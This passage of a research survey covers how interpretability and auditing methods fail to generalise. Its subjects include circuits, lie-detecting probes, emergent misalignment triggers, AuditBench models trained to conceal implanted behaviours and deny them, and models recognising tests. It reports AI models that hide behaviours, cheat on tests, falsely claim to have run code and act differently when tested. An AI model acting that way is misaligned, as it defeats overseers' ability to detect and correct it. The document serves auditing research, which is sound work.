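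The informal post recommends reporting the variance along with the average. It also warns against trying one explanation of the variance after another until one fits. A pattern found that way needs to be checked on fresh prompts, just as an auditor rechecks suspicious subgroups.

### Circuits on new prompts

A circuit is a subnetwork that researchers claim carries out a task. To find one, they typically estimate how much each connection in a model contributes to the right answer, average the estimates over many prompts, and keep the connections with the highest scores. They then replace the activity outside the circuit with activity from a prompt that has a different answer. One common measure of faithfulness is

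(m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)),

where m is the average margin by which the model prefers the right answer to the other prompt's answer, and "empty" means that the researchers replaced everything. A score of 1 matches the full model, and 0 is no better than the empty circuit. Scores can exceed 1, so a circuit that scores 1.4 on half of the prompts and 0.6 on the other half can look perfect on average.

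In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested whether circuits carry over between versions of the same task. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the complexity, sentence structure or subject matter, and found a separate circuit for each from 600 prompts. They then ran each circuit on 200 test prompts from a related version and compared it with the circuit found for that version. They counted a failure when the transferred circuit did worse by more than their estimate of the noise. The table combines results for three language models.

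| Task | Both circuits carry over | Only one does | Neither does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the person who receives something | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Recalling which item is in which box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs of versions | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Circuits for continuing a sequence carried over in every case, so changing the prompts does not always break an explanation. Circuits for the other tasks often failed to carry over, though some of the failures were small. One of the largest was on prompts that listed items in boxes, where a circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

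A mixed set of prompts does not guarantee a better explanation. Rai and colleagues combined addition and box prompts in equal numbers and found one circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. Of the mixed circuit's connections, 28% appeared in both single-task circuits, 70% in only one and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit therefore seems to combine two mechanisms, and a researcher who relied on its high scores could mistake it for one. Varied prompts help to reveal this only if the researcher also examines each group separately.

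An older result shows that a circuit can carry over to new prompts and still be incomplete. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) searched again for the circuit that names the recipient, using prompts that repeat more of the names. All 26 parts of the original circuit and every connection between them reappeared, but the circuit needed 10 or 20 additional connections for the new prompts. Missing connections like these could also explain why so many circuits carry over in only one direction.

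A circuit that reappears on new prompts isn't necessarily specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models, with 1,000 prompts for each task. At the level of attention heads and larger blocks, parts that appeared in at least half of a task's prompts made up a median of 88.6% of each prompt's circuit. Yet disabling a task's own circuit reduced accuracy on it by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling other tasks' circuits, so much of what recurred was general-purpose. Circuits of individual neurons were more specific, but the median overlap fell from 88.6% to 3.9%. A second method of finding circuits gave a similar contrast.

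Choosing the most faithful of several candidate circuits can also backfire. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) found pairs of equal-sized circuits in which the one that better matched the full model did worse on held-out prompts. In one set of such pairs, the more faithful circuit did worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points. This average covers only pairs that the faithfulness score ranked wrongly, so it is not the expected loss from using the score to choose a circuit.

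### Linear probes on new kinds of data

A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, can be highly accurate on familiar data without having found the property it is meant to detect. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested probes for harmful requests that were more than 98% accurate on data like their training set. On other datasets, their accuracy fell by 15 to 99 percentage points.

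Lie detectors can also fail on data unlike their training data. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks as probes on four language models. In the training data, an instruction told the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. With the most data and access, the probes had an average AUC (where 0.5 is chance) of 0.99 on new statements of this kind and 0.67 on other kinds of lie. The probes for two of the models were at chance on lies in which pressure made the model change its usual answer. Training on more examples of instructed lies slightly lowered the average score on the other kinds, perhaps because the probes fitted details of the training set more closely.

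When a probe does poorly on new data, the signal it needs may still be present. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a probe on role-played deception and tested it on three other datasets, where its AUC was 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606. Probes trained on those datasets reached 0.869 to 0.950. They then searched the 100 leading directions in the role-play activations for those that transferred best. With 8 to 15 of these directions, a probe trained on role-play did nearly as well as the probes trained on the new data.

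The search used labelled examples from the new datasets, so it shows what is possible but not what an auditor could achieve without those labels. Picking the same number of directions by how much the activations varied along them worked much worse on the two harder datasets. This is further evidence, after the bracket models, that variation is a poor guide to importance.

More varied training data can help a probe find a general signal. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind worked well on the others, but had an AUC of only about 0.55 on two further kinds of lie. In one, the model changed its answer to agree with the user. In the other, the user asked it to play a dishonest person, so that a true statement counted as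 the lie.

A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each, but this doesn't show that it would detect a new kind of lie, because its training included every kind it was tested on. A general signal also isn't necessarily the one that the model uses. Adding the general direction to the activations slightly worsened the model's preference for correct answers, while adding directions specific to one kind of statement improved it.

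A probe can also keep working when the model changes. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) reports on probes for unsafe prompts that were trained on four language models and applied unchanged to two successors of each. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on the prompt set used for training. On a second prompt set, not used for training, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053. These figures compare models on the same prompts, so they do not show whether the probe works equally well on both sets.

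A method may appear to generalise only because the test data differ too little from the training data. *Rift* (2026) trained a lie detector on one topic and got a perfect AUC of 1.0 on others. However, every lie came from a prompt that began by proposing a fiction game, and every honest answer came from a short, direct question. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to recognise the template. Testing on new topics could not rule this out, because the template stayed the same.

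### What a limited claim has to state

An explanation can reasonably cover only some inputs, as long as the claim includes its limits. Four dimensions may be enough for someone who wants to know how the bracket model handles short, familiar sequences, even if they fail on other inputs. The claim could then be that four dimensions, fitted to 1,000 training sequences, reproduce nearly all predictions on sequences of up to 30 symbols with structures seen in training. Saying that "the head uses four dimensions to match brackets" would be a much broader claim because it leaves out these limits.

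Researchers who make a limited claim should also report how much the effect varies between inputs and which changes to the inputs they tested. If they claim that a component causes the behaviour, they need to state the assumptions behind that conclusion. In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) reviewed ten interpretability papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. They ask researchers to list these assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if they were false.

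A person has to be able to check whether an explanation applies to a new input. Rai and colleagues argue that a circuit's scope should follow the model's computation rather than the name of a task, and they tried to find suitable groups of prompts by clustering. In all seven pairs where neither version's circuit worked on the other, the clusters largely separated the two versions. For the other pairs, the circuits found from the clusters were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. How to assign a new prompt to the right group remains an open question.

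A probe that works only on a narrow range of inputs is of little use for monitoring conversations with the public, because users choose the inputs. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes built to detect when users ask Google's language model for help with cyberattacks. Existing designs trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, where the harmful part may be a small fraction of the text. Probes did better when they responded to the highest-scoring passage instead of an average over the whole prompt. Broad coverage also required varied training data, and the probes were still vulnerable to people who kept adapting their attacks.

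## Searching language models for behaviours that appear only on some prompts

People can type anything into a chatbot, so an auditor cannot list every relevant input, as a tester can with two animals and two backgrounds. Suppose an auditor chooses 50 topics, 10 formats and 20 system prompts (standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation). These combine into 10,000 opening prompts. If the user can continue in 100 ways at each of the next two turns, there are 100 million conversations to test. Testing them all would still miss any behaviour that depends on a topic outside the 50. Language models also usually generate text partly at random, so a single reply to each prompt may not reveal a behaviour.

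### Triggers left over from training

A trigger is a feature of a prompt that switches on a behaviour the model does not otherwise show. Someone can plant one deliberately, but models also pick up triggers by accident during fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples). In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it also misbehaved on unrelated topics, for example by giving dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) recount that the model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

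A behaviour that appears at a rate of 20% is easy to notice, but Dubiński and colleagues looked for models that seem normal on ordinary questions. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were for harmless dishes without fish. They then asked the model pairs of questions that differed mainly in whether they mentioned fish or the sea.

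| Subject of the question | Misaligned answers, ordinary version | Misaligned answers, sea version |
|---|---|---|
| Making a quick buck (in the maritime industry) | 0% | 4.3% |
| Being bored on a road trip (a fishing trip) | 0% | 8.7% |
| Inviting historical figures to a (seafood) dinner party | 0% | 1.4% |

Training on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations had a similar effect. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. With a system prompt that told it to write its answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0%. Training on the insecure code first and then on 10,000 helpful conversations lowered the rate with this system prompt to 0.41%. At that rate, an auditor who already knew the trigger would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing a misaligned one.

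Some triggers are hard to guess even for someone who knows the training data. In another 2025 experiment, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on about 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that fitted Hitler's biography. All 90 questions asked for the reply in the same unusual format, and the model took on the persona only when a prompt asked for that format. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the training with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play, to try to keep the persona out of other conversations. In most of the resulting models, the format alone rarely or never brought out the persona, but adding the system prompt from training brought it out almost every time. The opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, also brought it out at a substantial rate.

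The persona in those models depended on two features at once, so a test that varied one feature at a time could have missed it. The models also behaved differently from one another, although they differed only in their random seeds. With one loosely related system prompt, some never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time.

These experiments were small, and the researchers knew which triggers to try because they had chosen the training data. There is some evidence of the same problem in more realistic training. Dubiński and colleagues cite a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues in which safety training on chat-like prompts removed misaligned behaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in agentic tests, where the model carries out tasks with tools.

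The questions in a test also affect how different two models appear. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) point out that most studies of emergent misalignment reuse the small original set of questions. They add that the measured rates of misalignment depend on those questions, the judge and the cut-offs. They tracked eight kinds of misaligned behaviour across 8 models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, and found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways.

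### How an automated audit works

No person could write enough prompts to cover this range, so auditors now use language models to write and run them. One model, the investigator, tests another, the target, in a repeated cycle:

1. The investigator proposes scenarios, such as a user who asks for feedback on a business plan with an obvious flaw.
2. It plays the user, sometimes for many turns, and records the target's replies.
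3. A judge, which may be the investigator or a separate model, reads the transcripts and marks those with worrying or strange behaviour.
4. The investigator chooses new scenarios that follow up on what it found or cover what it has not tried.

Petri, a tool that Anthropic published in 2025, expands each of a set of short written descriptions, called seeds, into a conversation of several turns and scores the transcript. Other tools search more widely. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), in *WeirdChat*, used automated methods to bring out more than 1,300 behavioural patterns in language models.

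Such searches can show that a behaviour exists, but not how often users will encounter it, because the investigator favours prompts that produce it. Ordinary significance tests do not apply either because, as in some other audits, the investigator chooses each test based on earlier results.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an automated investigator finds implanted behaviours. The researchers fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering every user, making up citations about AI safety, or giving only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

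The team implanted each behaviour in two ways, training some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the team trained them not to, also in two ways. The weaker method used only examples of replies that kept the behaviour hidden, while the stronger one also used confessions as examples of what to avoid. With 14 behaviours, this gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

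The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model. It could chat with the target, set the target's system prompt and, in most configurations, use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A separate model counted the audit as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers ran 16 audits for every combination of target and tool.

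| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing a plain text, with a varied batch of prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a varied batch of prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply the tool has begun, with a varied batch of prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without the batches | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri conversations | 30.9% |
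| Steering the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools used another language model to write batches of prompts. Without that help, the same tools were no better than ordinary chat. This suggests that variety matters, but the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from that of the number of prompts. Part of the gain came from the investigator using the tools more. When the investigator had to write its own texts for the target to continue, it did not use the tool at all in two thirds of the audits.

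Varied prompts can reveal what triggers a behaviour. In ordinary chat, the investigator rarely discovered the target model's favouritism towards Anthropic staff, because it had no reason to claim to work there. When a tool had the target write users' messages, some of those users said they were from Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated people from different companies. With this tool, the investigator identified the favouritism in 15 of 16 audits of one model and 14 of 16 of another.

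Petri's results show how a narrow set of scenarios can hurt an inspection. The researchers used its 106 default seeds, many of which concern high-stakes sabotage. When the investigator had summaries of the resulting conversations, it discovered a tendency to agree with mistaken users in 41 of 64 audits, up from 17 with chat alone. But it discovered a model's excessive concern for animals in only 37 of 64, down from 60. Investigators with summaries sent the target about a third as many test messages, and half of these investigators used their messages to follow up ideas from Petri.

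### How the training method changes the results

Success depended heavily on the target's training. Averaged over all tools, the investigator succeeded in 51.3% of audits of models trained on documents with the weaker training against confession, but in 22.2% of audits of models trained on demonstrations with the stronger training. For the second group, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

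The best tool, which has the target model continue a passage of plain text, succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of audits of the two groups of models trained on documents. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, so its rate for models trained on demonstrations must have been only about 31%. The tool may work partly because plain text resembles the documents used in training.

The usefulness of tools that examine the target's internals also depended on the training. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Useful evidence did not always lead to the right guess. When one target had learned to cheat on programming tests, a sparse autoencoder found features related to programming competitions, but the investigator then asked general questions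 about coding and missed the cheating.

Like the failures planted in image classifiers, implanted behaviours let researchers count how many they miss. But the success rates in finding them are not estimates for natural behaviours. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model, which may make implanted behaviours easier to find than ones that emerge more diffusely. Other natural behaviours could be easier to find than implanted ones, since the model may not have been trained to deny them. The ranking of the tools may not carry over to natural behaviours either, because it changed with the training method.

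The scoring also counts an investigator with one right guess and nine wrong ones as successful, although a real auditor would still have to find out which guess was right. The success rates do not measure how often the investigator would raise a false alarm about a model without a hidden behaviour. Llama also has quirks of its own, so a guess that counts as wrong may describe a real quirk.

### Forecasting behaviours too rare to observe

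Even the right kind of prompt may produce a behaviour too rarely for an auditor to see it. To forecast rare failures, Jones and colleagues started from each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one reply to it shows the behaviour. For a specific reply, such as a sentence with instructions for making a dangerous chemical, they calculated this chance from the probability the model gives each successive word. This works even if the chance is one in many millions.

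To make a forecast, they convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p).

Higher probabilities give higher scores. Let Q(n) be the score that one prompt in n exceeds. The statistical theory of extreme values suggests that, for large n, the logarithm of this share often follows a straight line:

log(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b, so Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

The slope a is negative because fewer prompts exceed higher scores. The researchers estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test set, then extend the line to a larger n. The forecast probability is e^(−e^(−Q(n))).

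The table shows an invented example in which the line fits exactly. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves −log p.

| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | Test set |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test set |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

An auditor who read one reply to each of the 1,000 test prompts would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts would produce the behaviour about one time in ten.

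Jones and colleagues tested this with generated requests for instructions about 19 chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They report that the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was larger, a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some forecasts must have been far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed the scores follow a bell curve.

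Because the forecast uses only the ten highest scores, a few unusual prompts can change the slope. The forecast also covers only the kinds of prompt in the sample. If the sample contained only ordinary questions, a forecast for the model trained on fish recipes might not hold for questions about fishing trips. People trying to misuse a model may also change their prompts in response to its replies.

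When many different replies could show a behaviour, the researchers had to sample 100 to 500 replies per prompt, which takes a lot of compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) presents a more efficient way to estimate each prompt's risk and uses these estimates to forecast the worst risk among unseen prompts. This forecast also depends on the new prompts coming from the same distribution as the tested ones.

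### When a model recognises a test

Artificial prompts can vary in topic, format and length and still all look like tests. This shared feature can mislead an auditor, just as grass can when it appears in every photograph of a cow. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that it may also behave worse, if it treats the test as a simulation without real consequences.

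Language models can often tell tests from real conversations. Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models did so better than chance, though *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that they remained below a simple human baseline. Williams and colleagues later asked GPT-5.2 whether it was looking at a test or a real conversation. They also used a monitor to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning in each conversation for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test.

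| Conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Mention of an alignment test in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% |
| Real conversations with a new final reply | 5.12% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% |

Scheming here means secretly pursuing goals developers did not intend, and reward hacking means getting a good score without doing the task properly. GPT-5.2 seemed to recognise the tests mainly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

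Counting how often a model mentions being tested can be misleading, because the model might recognise tests without mentioning them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for two Claude models. Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but mentioned them unprompted less often (2.3% compared with 11.0%). This weakens a check in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which found that Beam mentioned being tested about as often in most of its safety tests as in real use.

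Models that recognise a test do not always change their behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which only 5 of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%, and a 2026 study in which mentions of a test had little effect on behaviour. But OpenAI reports that this awareness has already influenced the results of some alignment tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess one leading model because it mentioned being tested so often. The size of the problem probably varies between models and between tests.

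### Tests built from real conversations

Replaying real conversations avoids most of these signs of testing. Williams and colleagues did this to predict misbehaviour before a model's release, drawing on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 classified the replayed conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones (see table).

Replaying is harder when a model uses tools, because its actions depend on files and websites that may have changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. The team therefore had GPT-5.4 imitate the tools' responses in coding tasks that OpenAI employees had set. They gave it a copy of the original code, records of earlier tool use and other aids. They then showed another copy of GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. It chose the simulated session 49.5% of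 the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had no aids, the figure was 11.6%. However, the researchers had refined the simulation against this same judge, so a different judge might tell the sessions apart more often.

Outside auditors usually cannot see private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. They had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies with the rates in real use. The predicted rates were within a factor of about 11 of the real ones 95% of the time. That is too imprecise to estimate an individual rate, but the rates ranged over four orders of magnitude, so the predictions could still separate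 common failures from rare ones.

WildChat was much less useful for failures that involve tools or longer tasks, such as misrepresenting finished work. Errors for six such categories were about 37 times as large as for the others. Most WildChat conversations are short, and about 3% consist only of a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from four companies by how often GPT-5.4 judged their WildChat replies to be misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published Petri scores, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 possible pairs in the same order. This is surprising because Petri uses artificial scenarios to look for serious misbehaviour, while WildChat consists mostly of everyday questions. Everyday failures may reflect a general tendency that also matters in serious cases, or common failures, such as made-up facts, may dominate Petri's overall scores too. The researchers do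 not know which explanation is right. If the second is, neither ranking would be much use for judging rare, serious behaviour.

### Fine-tuning instead of searching for the prompt

Another approach does not require the auditor to find the trigger. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, start from the idea that a model can learn a behaviour more easily if it already shows it on some prompts. The method has four steps:

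1. Collect a few hundred examples of the suspected behaviour, without any trigger.
2. Fine-tune the model on them, but change only a small, randomly chosen fraction of the trainable weights.
3. Score how strongly the model then shows the behaviour on new prompts, and divide by its score after fine-tuning all the trainable weights.
4. Compare the result with that of a similar model thought not to have the behaviour, or with how easily the same model learns other behaviours.

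The ratio in the third step adjusts for how hard each behaviour is to learn. If a model scores 32 out of 100 with limited fine-tuning and 50 with full fine-tuning, the ratio is 0.64.

The researchers trained five versions of a small model, Qwen3-8B, each with a different hidden behaviour, such as ignoring flaws in a user's reasoning. The behaviour appeared only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the replies. Five control models saw the same system prompts in training but always behaved well. Ten prompting methods failed to distinguish the two groups. After 5% of the weights were fine-tuned, each model with a hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control did.

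Changing too few weights teaches the model nothing, while changing too many reduces its difference from the control. For most of these behaviours, the difference was largest when 3 to 10% of the weights were changed, but for leaving tasks unfinished it was largest at 10 to 50%, so an auditor would have to try several fractions.

The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from Qwen3-14B, the model they were made from. All seven had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training against confession, the combination on which most tools failed in the Llama tests. The fine-tuning examples only had to be related to the hidden behaviour. For a model sceptical of AI regulation, the researchers used replies that dismissed internal safety checks and favoured rapid release. However, they had selected models that already showed their behaviour clearly compared with Qwen3-14B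 before this fine-tuning, so harder cases remain untested.

Two further tests involved behaviours that nobody had implanted. Google's Gemma 3 27B writes replies that express apparent distress, but only after several turns. With 15 to 25% of the trainable weights, it reached about the same level of distress as with all of them, while two control models did not. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it cannot, which Chowdhury and colleagues had discovered with a large prompt search. With 5% of the trainable weights, the ratio was 0.64 for this behaviour. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours for which the search had found no prompts.

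The Qwen result has another possible explanation. Developers commonly train models not to insult users or recommend drugs, and that training could make these behaviours slow to learn whether or not some prompt triggers them. The five small models and their controls are better evidence because each model differed from its control only in the hidden behaviour.

Kane and colleagues have not measured how often the method misses a hidden behaviour or reports one that is not there. They also have not compared it with other methods in a realistic audit or established how closely the examples must resemble the behaviour. The auditor must be able to fine-tune the model and must already suspect the behaviour, so a broad audit would need a varied set of suspected behaviours instead of a varied set of prompts. A positive result also does not identify the trigger, so the auditor cannot tell how often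 users will cause the behaviour.
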